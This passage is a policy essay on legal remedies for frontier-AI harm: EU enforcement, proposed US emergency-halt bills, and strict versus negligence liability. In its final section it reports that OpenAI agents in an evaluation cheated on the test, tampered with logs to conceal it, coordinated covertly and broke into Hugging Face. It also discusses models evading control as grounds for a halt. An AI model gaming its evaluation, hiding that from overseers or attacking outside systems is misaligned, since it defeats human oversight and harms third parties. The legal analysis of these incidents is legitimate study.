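The Canadian compromise would suit AI. It would spare careful laboratories from punishment without making the government reconstruct what happened inside them. It would reduce safety only slightly if the authority could still halt the project, since a halt protects the public whether or not anyone was careless.

### What developers risk today

The Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. Where necessary, it can ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. It can use these powers even if no damage has occurred.

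Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines only when a developer is at fault, meaning that it acted "intentionally or negligently", the same condition that the court applied in Deutsche Wohnen. A company that knowingly ignores a formal request would easily meet this condition. A more likely weakness is that the 3 percent maximum from the example above is too small to make a developer withdraw a very profitable model.

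American state fines are far smaller. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A company with annual sales of $30 billion takes in $1 million about every 18 minutes. Such fines may persuade it to publish a safety framework, which costs little, but they would not persuade it to delay an important model.

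### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The federal bill would impose much higher daily fines. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer that violates its transparency or reporting duties would owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. The penalty clause does not require intent or negligence, but some duties depend on what the developer knows. For example, the 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident starts only once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

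A developer that loses control of a model must report the incident even if nobody is hurt, and it would owe a penalty for missing the deadline, even by honest mistake. This is close to what Hernández wants, except that the offence is the failure to report, and the loss of control is not itself illegal.

Other penalties in the bill are weaker. Companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI within three years, and have more than $50 million in revenue, would have to register before developing or running a frontier model or face a penalty of $10,000 a day, which is $3.65 million a year. The very largest developers would also have to hire an independent evaluator to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. They would owe penalties for refusing the evaluator access or failing to answer its reports, but not for an unfavourable judgement alone. Representative Lori Trahan,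 one of the bill's authors, proposed in November to let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, which would close much of this gap.

The bill's strongest power is an emergency order that would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The danger would have to come from certain weapons or cyberattacks, from an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, or from a model evading control.

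A provisional order could start before the secretary completed the written finding and would last at most 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The fine for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day. If the government proved a violation, a judge would have to enforce the order. Anyone who wilfully broke it could face up to 10 years in prison.

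The test for issuing an emergency order is vague, and the company and the government may disagree about whether a disaster is imminent. But once the order is issued, the company knows which model it may not run, and an inspector can check whether it is running. It is therefore much fairer to punish the company for violating the order, without proof of fault, than to punish it for having misjudged the risk.

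The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) welcomes the power to switch off models but doubts that the government would know when to use it. The bill provides no subpoenas for investigating an incident and no protection for whistleblowers. Only the evaluators of roughly five companies would have to alert the secretary to an imminent risk, and the secretary would not have to act on the alert. These gaps lower the chance of detection, which weakens the deterrent effect of the daily penalties. A company that hid an incident for a year with a 10 percent chance of discovery would face an expected penalty of $36.5 million.

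### A judge, 50 casualties and $1 billion

Under Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act, a judge would decide whether the government could block a model. The company confirmed on 16 October 2026 that it was circulating the draft among legislators (The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*).

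Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that the draft would bar every other federal agency from halting a model on its own.

This is an outcome definition of the kind Hernández criticises, but the court would apply it before the outcome, which removes her most basic objection. Its threshold is also far below extinction, so the government needs to show only that a much smaller disaster is close. The judge would still have to choose between experts' forecasts.

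Under this test, the government probably could not halt the model in either of two hypothetical cases. In the first, evaluators give a model a 2 percent chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people over the next year. That is an average of 200 deaths, four times the threshold, but a judge may well decide that a 2 percent chance spread over a year is not imminent. In the second, a model has a 90 percent chance of causing a $900 million cyberattack within a week. That is certainly imminent, but the damage is too small to meet the test.

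Requiring imminent harm also delays the decision until a halt may no longer work. A judge can stop a company from running a model on its own servers, but can't recall copies that the model or a thief has placed elsewhere. It would be safer to stop a project when its developer refuses an evaluation or crosses a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. Neither event shows that a disaster is near, so neither would be enough by itself under the reported test.

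Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that none of the recent incidents with AI agents caused damage on this scale. A judge might still have been able to halt the models involved, because the test concerns what a model might do next. But a government lawyer would have had to argue that a billion-dollar disaster was close when the record contained only much smaller incidents.

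Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading laboratories have offered, but "weaker" than the House's FRONTIER Act. One likely reason is that the House bill also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and autonomous acts that would amount to murder or extortion. Another worry is that Anthropic is helping to write a law that would regulate it.

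The best defence of the draft is that a power to shut down AI companies could easily become a political weapon. Anthropic has recently been subject to such power. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026, and export-control restrictions forced it to suspend two models in June. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day (The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). A judge and a high threshold would make arbitrary shutdowns harder. The draft also includes earlier controls, such as mandatory testing, outside evaluation and incident reports, so a halt would be a last resort.

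That defence is a better argument for having a judge decide than for the threshold the judge applies. A court could just as well check whether a company had failed a required test, which would be easier than forecasting a catastrophe. The threshold is reasonable for emergencies, but if it were the only legal ground for stopping a model, the order would usually come too late.

### The bills in December 2026

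Only the European powers are in force. The American proposals differ mainly in who could stop a model and when.

| Measure | Who could order a halt | Main condition | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Withdrawal is necessary and appropriate | In force, with enforcement since August |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | House bill, under revision |
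| Draft AEGIS Act | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk from one of three dangers | Private draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A reported incident | House bill, in committee |

The AI Kill Switch Act would impose penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

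Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor, had hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote. Instead, Trahan published an outline of her revisions on 19 November, and the full text had still not appeared ten days later (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). Lieu wants his own bill passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

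Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, the Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override the veto.

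## Product liability and other liability without fault

People injured by a product usually have to sue for compensation, because fines and stop orders do not provide it. Under the ordinary rule of negligence, they must prove that the defendant took too little care. Courts drop that requirement for some dangerous activities and, at least in name, for defective products.

### Care and activity

Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) works out how each rule changes the behaviour of someone who endangers strangers. Suppose a company can spend 0, 2 or 5 on precautions each time it does a dangerous job, and an accident would cost a stranger 100.

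| Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Expected loss | Total cost | Company's cost under strict liability | Company's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4% | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 3% | 3 | 8 | 8 | 5 |

Spending 2 gives the lowest total cost. Spending 5 would cost another 3 and reduce the expected loss by only 1. Under strict liability, the company bears the total cost, so it chooses 2. Under negligence, a court that knows these figures treats 2 as reasonable care. The company must then pay for its accidents only if it spends less than 2, so it again chooses 2.

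Negligence and strict liability differ when courts make mistakes. Under negligence, if a judge wrongly requires a company to spend 5 on care, the company will comply, because spending 5 costs less than spending 2 and paying for accidents. Under strict liability, the judge never has to decide how much care was right. The company decides, and it usually knows its technology better than the judge does. It also has no reason to hide how careful it was, and the victim doesn't have to work out what happened inside the company.

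But strict liability depends more than negligence on getting the damages right. If courts award only 30 for a loss of 100, a company expects to pay 3 if it takes no care and 3.2 in total if it spends 2 on care, so it will take no care. Under negligence, the company would still take care, because spending 2 saves it an expected payment of 3. Payments can fall short of the loss because the law doesn't compensate some kinds of loss, or because the company can't pay.

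Another advantage of strict liability is that it discourages dangerous activities that are worth less than their full cost. Even with the best level of care, each job leaves strangers with an expected loss of 4, which a careful company doesn't have to pay for under negligence. Suppose five possible jobs are worth 12, 9, 7, 5 and 3 to the company. Under negligence it does all five, since each is worth more than the 2 it spends on care. Under strict liability it does only the first three, because the others are worth less than their full cost of 6. Society gains 10 from the three jobs (28 minus 18) but only 6 from all five (36 minus 30).

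This is why the driver in Weil's example skips needless trips if he must pay for the people he hits. Shavell adds that taxi companies would raise their fares to cover pedestrians' injuries, so people would take fewer taxis. A court could try to get the same result under negligence by asking whether each trip was worthwhile, but it would rarely know enough to decide. For an AI developer, the equivalent decision might be whether to release a model to millions of people or only a few hundred testers.

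Pedestrians can also prevent accidents by staying at home, but they have less reason to do so if drivers always pay for the harm. Shavell proves that no rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can lead both sides to choose the right level of activity, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. Strict liability is therefore the better choice when reducing the injurer's activity matters more than reducing the victim's, as it does when most victims could do nothing to avoid the danger.

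The argument changes again if the victims are customers. Restaurant-goers who know the risk of food poisoning will weigh it along with the price of a meal. If they misjudge the risk, strict liability corrects for the mistake, because the menu price then includes the cost of compensating them. Shavell excludes deaths from this conclusion in a footnote, since money cannot compensate a dead diner. Someone who underestimates a deadly risk will still eat out too often. Compensation for extinction has the same problem, because everyone would be dead.

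### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts have long applied strict liability to people who keep wild animals or use explosives. A company that cracks a neighbour's wall while blasting rock has to pay for the damage even if it followed every safety procedure.

The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and academics, summarises state law in volumes called Restatements, which courts often follow. The current Restatement calls an activity abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

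The first condition excludes many activities that most people would call dangerous. In 1990 a federal appeals court considered a case about a railway car that had leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, near Chicago. The owner of the rail yard wanted the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical to pay nearly $1 million for the clean-up without proof of fault. Judge Richard Posner rejected the strict liability claim because railway cars do not leak if people maintain and handle them properly, so he thought negligence law gave everyone enough reason to prevent such accidents.

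Shavell (2019), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, would keep the requirement that an activity be dangerous but abolish the requirement that it be uncommon. The second requirement exempts hunting, construction and the transmission of natural gas from strict liability, however dangerous they are. One defence of the exemption is that drivers expose each other to similar risks, so strict liability would mostly move money around among them at great legal expense. This is reasonable for cars but much less so for gas pipelines, since few people who live beside a pipeline own one. The requirement also means that a company with a new technology could start out strictly liable and lose that liability as its product became popular, even if the product was as dangerous as before.

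### From a power tool to a test of reasonableness

In 1957 William Greenman was shaping a piece of wood on a Shopsmith, a home power tool his wife had given him, when the wood flew out and hit him on the forehead. His experts testified that the screws holding parts of the machine together were inadequate. The manufacturer replied that he had waited too long to complain of a broken warranty. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the Supreme Court of California held that he didn't need a warranty. A manufacturer was strictly liable if a defect in its product injured someone, because the company that put the product on the market should bear the cost of the injury.

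The American Law Institute adopted this approach in 1965 in section 402A of its Second Restatement, and most states followed. Under that section, someone who sold a product in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition had to pay for the injuries it caused, even if they had "exercised all possible care".

Strict liability works well for manufacturing defects. If a bottle explodes because of a hairline crack, the court can compare it with the bottle that the manufacturer meant to make. How the crack got there doesn't matter. But if someone complains about a car's design, every car of that model is as the manufacturer intended. The court needs another standard, because if manufacturers had to pay for every injury their products caused, a company that sells kitchen knives would owe money for every cut finger.

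Under the Institute's Third Restatement on product liability (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. A court must therefore compare the cost of a safer design with the injuries it would prevent, much as a negligence court would compare care of 2 with care of 5. The test formally concerns the product, not the engineers' conduct. In practice, engineers who take reasonable care will usually produce a reasonable design, so the result is close to negligence.

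Some states make it easier for victims to win. Since 1978, plaintiffs in California have been able to win a design case by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, they can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

### Software that learns

Manufacturing defects are rare in software because one copy is normally identical to the next, so victims will usually have to argue that the design is defective. For example, an AI agent might delete a user's family photos in one of every 10,000 sessions, causing an average loss of 500 euros. A confirmation step would cost 1 cent a session and reduce the deletions to one in 100,000. The expected loss would fall from 5 cents a session to half a cent, so the confirmation step is a reasonable alternative, and the agent is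 defective without it.

If no developer knew how to prevent the deletions, the users' losses would be the same, but the users could not point to a safer design, so they would probably lose their case under the Third Restatement. They could argue that nobody should have sold the agent at all, but the Restatement leaves room for this argument only in extreme cases. The American test for design defects therefore gives the least protection against dangers that engineers do not yet know how to remove, and Shavell's argument about activity applies most strongly to those dangers.

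Victims must also prove that the defect caused the damage. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He could blame the developer, who could in turn blame his vague instructions. Yao would examine the log of the interaction to find where the agent departed from the task it had permission to do. If an agent changes its own goals without checking with the user, Yao would apply strict product liability. This seems a sensible way to divide responsibility if the company keeps the log and has to hand it over.

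The man in Davos would also have trouble claiming because he lost only money, and product liability mainly covers injuries and property damage. It also gives nobody a claim for a near miss.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) argues that courts can extend general legal principles to AI as cases arise, and that special statutes tend to favour the large companies that help shape them. *Greenman* is a good example of courts changing the law without a legislature. But the court could rule only after Greenman was injured, and its ruling came six years after his accident. That is a poor model for a technology whose first serious accident could be very large.

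### The new European directive

The European Union has had strict product liability since 1985. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces those rules for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The new directive originally covered products marketed "after 9 December", and the old one covered only those marketed before that day, so neither would have covered a product first marketed on 9 December itself. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the wording to "after 8 December".

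Software now counts as a product, including AI that people use over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is responsible for it.

Under the European Union's product liability directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after its release. The directive's recitals, which guide courts but do not bind them, add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. A claimant does not have to propose a safer design, though courts may consider one when deciding what safety people are entitled to expect.

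Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes some of this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which may include new documents that explain complicated data. In some situations the court must presume part of the claim unless the company proves otherwise.

| What the claimant has to prove | When the court must presume it |
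|---|---|
| Defect | The company withholds evidence, the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or it obviously malfunctions in normal use |
| Causal link | The product is defective, and the damage is typical of such a defect |
| Defect, causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that what they allege is likely |
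| Damage | Never |

The presumption about safety rules links product liability to the bright-line rules that Hernández favours. If a law required a particular test and a developer skipped it, an injured user might be able to rely on that breach even if the regulator never fined the developer. Courts will have to decide which duties under the EU AI Act count as product safety rules for this purpose.

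Under a long-standing defence, a manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably appeared after it released the product. The defence doesn't apply if the defect came from software under the manufacturer's control or from a missing safety update. An AI developer that can still update its model therefore remains responsible for defects that arise after release, including those the model learns.

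The directive has large gaps as a response to catastrophic risk. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face, a company, could not have used it to claim for the attack by OpenAI's agents. Individuals can't recover for property they use exclusively for work, for purely financial losses, or for discrimination. A developer is also not liable if it proves that it neither placed the model on the market nor put it into service, which might well be true of a model that escapes during testing. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the European debate about responsibility, including for harm during testing and before commercial release.

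### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. The test is objective and depends on the most advanced accessible knowledge, not on what the company knew, so a developer gains nothing by ignoring research or avoiding tests. The relevant period continues after release for as long as the manufacturer controls the product. A developer that runs a model on its own servers therefore probably could not defend itself by showing that a defect was undiscoverable at release if researchers found it a year before the accident.

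The outcome will often depend on how a court describes the defect. Researchers have known for years that AI models sometimes behave in unexpected ways, but the particular failure that injured someone may be completely new. The defence has a good chance of succeeding if the court asks whether anyone could have discovered that failure, but will nearly always fail if the court asks whether people knew that such models were unreliable. Yao describes a similar dispute in American law, where some scholars argue that such failures are foreseeable as a class even if no individual failure is.

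Supporters of the defence say that a company can't prevent or insure against a danger that nobody knows about, so making it pay would discourage new products without making any of them safer. They are partly right, because the company doesn't know which precaution to take. But liability still gives it a reason to limit how many people use a poorly understood product and to pay for research into the unknown dangers.

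EU governments may depart from the defence to some extent. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, list nine countries that are keeping it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, some with exceptions for particular sectors. Finland has never allowed it and does not plan to start. A government can now remove it only for specific categories of products. It must show that the change is proportionate and serves the public interest, then wait up to six months while the European Commission considers the proposal. A country could try this for the most capable AI models without changing the rules for other products.

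### Late national laws

A directive binds governments, which have to write its rules into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only three of the 27 countries, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, had finished. Another twelve had drafts, seven had taken only early steps, and five had made no known public progress.

Germany published its new law on 27 October. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), the law's evidence rules go further than the directive's, because German courts can also order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and market regulators. An independent expert can first examine source code or training data to decide what should stay secret. Disclosure from third parties might help a claimant whose case depends on a model the defendant bought from another company.

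Other governments were still far behind days before the deadline. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that Austria had held a consultation but had not sent a bill to parliament. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported the same day that Ireland had not published a draft. In a country that misses the deadline, courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. If that isn't enough, a victim can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but may be able to sue the government for the delay.

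The old rules will also matter for years because they still apply to products already on the market. According to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the two systems are expected to operate side by side for about ten years. An AI model released in November 2026 would initially fall under the old rules, but a later update that changed it substantially could make it a new product, subject to the new rules.

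The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have helped people who sue under national fault rules, for example over discrimination by a recruitment system. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The directive would not have created strict liability. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

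Members of the European Parliament now disagree about whether to bring such rules back, even within the centrist alliance that supports the Commission's president. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one Green member compared the situation to an exploding phone charger, which nobody would call innovative. Italy already has its own rules, which since 30 September have allowed people harmed by AI to obtain evidence, benefit from a presumption of causation and sue the liability insurer directly (Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*).

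Britain may follow the EU on software. In October its Law Commission proposed treating software and AI as products under strict liability, but it will not publish its final report until late 2027 (Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"*, 2026).

### Does product liability make products safer?

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Shavell and the economist Mitchell Polinsky doubted that product liability is worth its cost for widely sold products. Companies that sell dangerous products lose customers, and regulators already set safety standards, so liability may add little. They looked at research on small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine and found no good evidence that liability had reduced accidents. By their estimate, legal and administrative costs come to about one dollar for every dollar that victims receive.

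The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied that Polinsky and Shavell had underestimated the benefits of product liability. They argued that regulators miss many dangers, and that lawsuits can bring out information that customers and officials would otherwise never see. They also argued that someone injured by a defective product has a right to hold the manufacturer to account, whether or not doing so reduces accidents. Polinsky and Shavell answered that such a costly system needs better evidence in its favour.

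Both sides of the debate over product liability have a reasonable argument about cars, which have well-informed regulators and plenty of published crash tests. The case against liability is weaker for advanced AI, because its regulators are new and its users can rarely judge the risk. Many of the possible victims would not be customers, and customers have little reason to pay more for a model that is safer for other people.

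There is some evidence from small aircraft that liability can even make accidents more likely. Since 1994, American law has generally protected manufacturers from lawsuits over small aircraft that are more than 18 years old. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared aircraft on either side of that age and found that accidents became less likely once the protection began. Pilots and owners took more precautions when they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. This finding fits Shavell's point about pedestrians, but it applies only where victims can take precautions themselves.

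The evidence on innovation is also mixed. In a 1993 study of American manufacturers, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that liability costs generally went with more research. At the average level of liability, research spending relative to sales was about 15 percent higher. One possible reason is that companies design safer products to avoid being sued. Very high liability costs, however, went with less research.

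Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied such a reversal in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* Around 1990, patients with failed jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied only the Teflon in the implants, because the small company that made them had gone bankrupt. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants followed, and several large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

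Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices, before and after the lawsuits, to account for changes that affected the whole industry. They found that implant patents fell by about 36 percent relative to the others. The suppliers' own patents on such materials did not fall significantly.

The study is good evidence that liability can stop useful work at companies that nobody is suing, if it drives away their suppliers. But a patent count cannot show how many of the missing implants would have helped patients rather than injured them. DuPont sold only a few cents' worth of Teflon for each jaw implant, so leaving the market cost it almost nothing. In 1998 Congress protected most suppliers of implant materials from such lawsuits, while the implant manufacturers remained liable.

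## Strict liability for harm caused by frontier AI

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to conceal the cheating, partly by interfering with logs.

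Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gave a somewhat different account at a panel in October, reported in *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (Keith, 2026). Mehta said that during a training run between May and July, the agents used a software package manager as a message board, then attacked Hugging Face for information about how OpenAI was scoring them. Hugging Face repelled the attack.

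Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who chaired the September hearing, offered a rule for such cases that is roughly strict liability for harm: "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged the senators to consider strict liability when AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Other Republicans worried about falling behind China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026) reports that the hearing closed without agreement on what to do next.

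### The case for strict liability

A developer decides in private which training data, safeguards and tests to use. Someone who sues for negligence has to find out what the developer decided and prove that a reasonable company would have done better. The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, calls this an "impossible burden" in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of a model law.

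The difficulty of proving carelessness also weakens deterrence. Suppose a safety measure costs $50 million and would prevent an expected $100 million of harm. If victims prove carelessness only 30 percent of the time, a developer that skips the measure expects to pay them $30 million, which saves it $20 million. Under strict liability, the same developer would expect to pay the full $100 million, so buying the measure would be cheaper.

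Plaintiffs can sometimes prove negligence even when the AI company holds the evidence, at least in the United States, where those whose claims survive the early stages can demand internal documents and question engineers under oath. Lawmakers could also keep the negligence standard but require the company to prove that it was careful, as the Future of Life Institute (2024) once proposed for models just below the most advanced ones. Hidden evidence is therefore a good reason to shift the burden of proof, but not by itself a reason to replace negligence with strict liability.

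A better reason for strict liability is that nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that negligence only obliges developers to follow well-established safety practices. Once a company has done so, it gains nothing in court by looking for better ones. Under strict liability, it still pays for accidents that established practices fail to prevent, so a new method that prevents them saves it money.

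The developer is also usually best able to prevent the harm. A small business that builds a booking service on someone else's model can't retrain it and may know little about its faults. Yet large developers can use contracts to shift the risk to such customers. One major provider's commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

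### The case against it

Under strict liability, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the defendant was careless but still has to prove that the defendant caused the harm, which is often harder. If a terrorist uses a modified model to make a weapon, a court has to consider what part the original developer, whoever modified the model, the business that offered it and the terrorist each played in causing the harm.

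The court also has to decide whether the attack would have happened without the model. Suppose a group has a 5 percent chance of making the weapon without the model and a 20 percent chance with it. If the group succeeds, the chance that it needed the model is (20 − 5)/20, or 75 percent, and a civil court would probably find that the model caused the attack. If the model raises the group's chance of success only from 5 to 8 percent, the chance that it needed the model is 3/8, or 37.5 percent. That is below the 50 percent that civil courts require, so the developer would owe nothing, even though its model made the attack 60 percent more likely.

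American courts have often reasoned this way about toxic chemicals. If the only evidence is statistical, the developer owes nothing unless its model more than doubled the risk, in which case it owes the full amount. Logs of the group's conversations with the model might show exactly how the model helped, but nobody will have logs if the group ran the model on its own computers.

Deliberate misuse also complicates liability, because courts sometimes treat a criminal's choice as breaking the causal link between the company and the harm. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability* that nuclear operators remain liable for what third parties do if the operators' own security was inadequate. The researchers think AI companies should keep a similar responsibility for misuse.

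Another objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause without paying them for all the good they do. Suppose a careful developer expects a new medical model to earn it a profit of $20 million, give other people $50 million in benefits they don't pay for, and cause $30 million in harm. Society would gain $40 million from the release. Under strict liability the developer would lose $10 million, so it would not release the model. Under negligence it would, because a careful developer would owe nothing for the harm.

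If other people gained only $5 million, society would lose $5 million from the release. Strict liability would then correctly stop it, while negligence would not. For the first case, Weil proposes subsidising useful work directly while still making developers pay for harm. This is sound economics, but a legislature can easily pass the liability law without the subsidy.

Companies can also learn from negligence cases against others which precautions to take. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver and lost its cargo. Few tugs carried a radio, but the court found the owner at fault because one cost little compared with the cargo. Other tug owners then knew they should buy one. Published safety standards, such as the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, could similarly influence what courts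 consider reasonable.

A strict liability judgment gives developers less guidance about precautions than a negligence judgment does, since the court decides only whether the model caused the harm and how much harm it caused. This advantage of negligence is probably small for frontier AI, because few cases will reach judgment, most will settle confidentially, and a ruling about a 2026 model may come when nobody uses it any more.

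### Centrepiece or gap-filler

Weil was replying to an article in Lawfare by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung. (Ramakrishnan later co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI companies according to their spending.) The three writers saw tort law, under which people sue for injuries, as useful but secondary. In Weil's summary, they wanted it to be a "gap-filler" until governments set up proper regulation. They doubted that it could deal with very large harms, worried that strict liability would hold back innovation, and thought court-made law might develop too slowly.

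Weil wants liability to be the main tool, with regulation covering what it misses. He thinks developers know far more about their models than an agency does. An agency has to guess in advance how dangerous a model is and how much each rule will cost, so some of its rules will be too strict and others too lax. A court makes a similar estimate after a particular system has failed in a particular way, so it has more information.

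He partly accepts the complaint that courts are slow, and wants legislatures to write the liability rules now. Developers change their behaviour because they expect to pay, and they can do this long before anyone wins a case. He also agrees that existing law does too little to deter very large harms, and would change the rules on damages and insurance to correct this.

The two sides are closer than "centrepiece" and "gap-filler" suggest. Under Weil's insurance requirement, a developer could not deploy its model if it could neither find affordable insurance nor raise enough capital of its own. That works much like a licence, except that an insurer makes the decision. He also accepts that some open-source releases may need direct regulation. For example, if Meta published a model that helped Chinese laboratories catch up, OpenAI might hurry and release something dangerous, but no court would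 make Meta pay for what OpenAI did.

Weil lists other limits. Companies can move to countries with weaker rules, governments may take over the laboratories, and liability works badly if a catastrophe comes without smaller accidents first. He also writes that no set of rules short of a global ban on AI above some capability threshold could ensure the safety of arbitrarily capable AI. He means this as a criticism of regulation, but if he is right, liability can't ensure safety either, and the ban is the kind of bright line that Hernández wants.

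Weil's argument is stronger for accidents whose damages a company could pay, but van der Merwe and his co-authors have the stronger argument about extinction, because a regulator can at least refuse permission before the harm occurs.

### A model bill for the states

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a draft law that any American state could adopt. It declares that developing, training and releasing frontier models are abnormally dangerous activities, so a court would not have to apply the Restatement's test.

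The bill combines strict liability with two thresholds, one for the developer and one for the model. The developer must have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 floating-point operations and must develop, maintain or control a frontier model. The 10^26 figure is in square brackets so that each state can choose its own. A frontier model must be able to work in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and be capable of causing a catastrophe.

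The other threshold concerns the harm. It must include at least one of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people
- property damage of more than $1 billion
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

Deaths and injuries count if they come from one event or from a single developer's models over any 12 months. The billion dollars is also a 12-month total.

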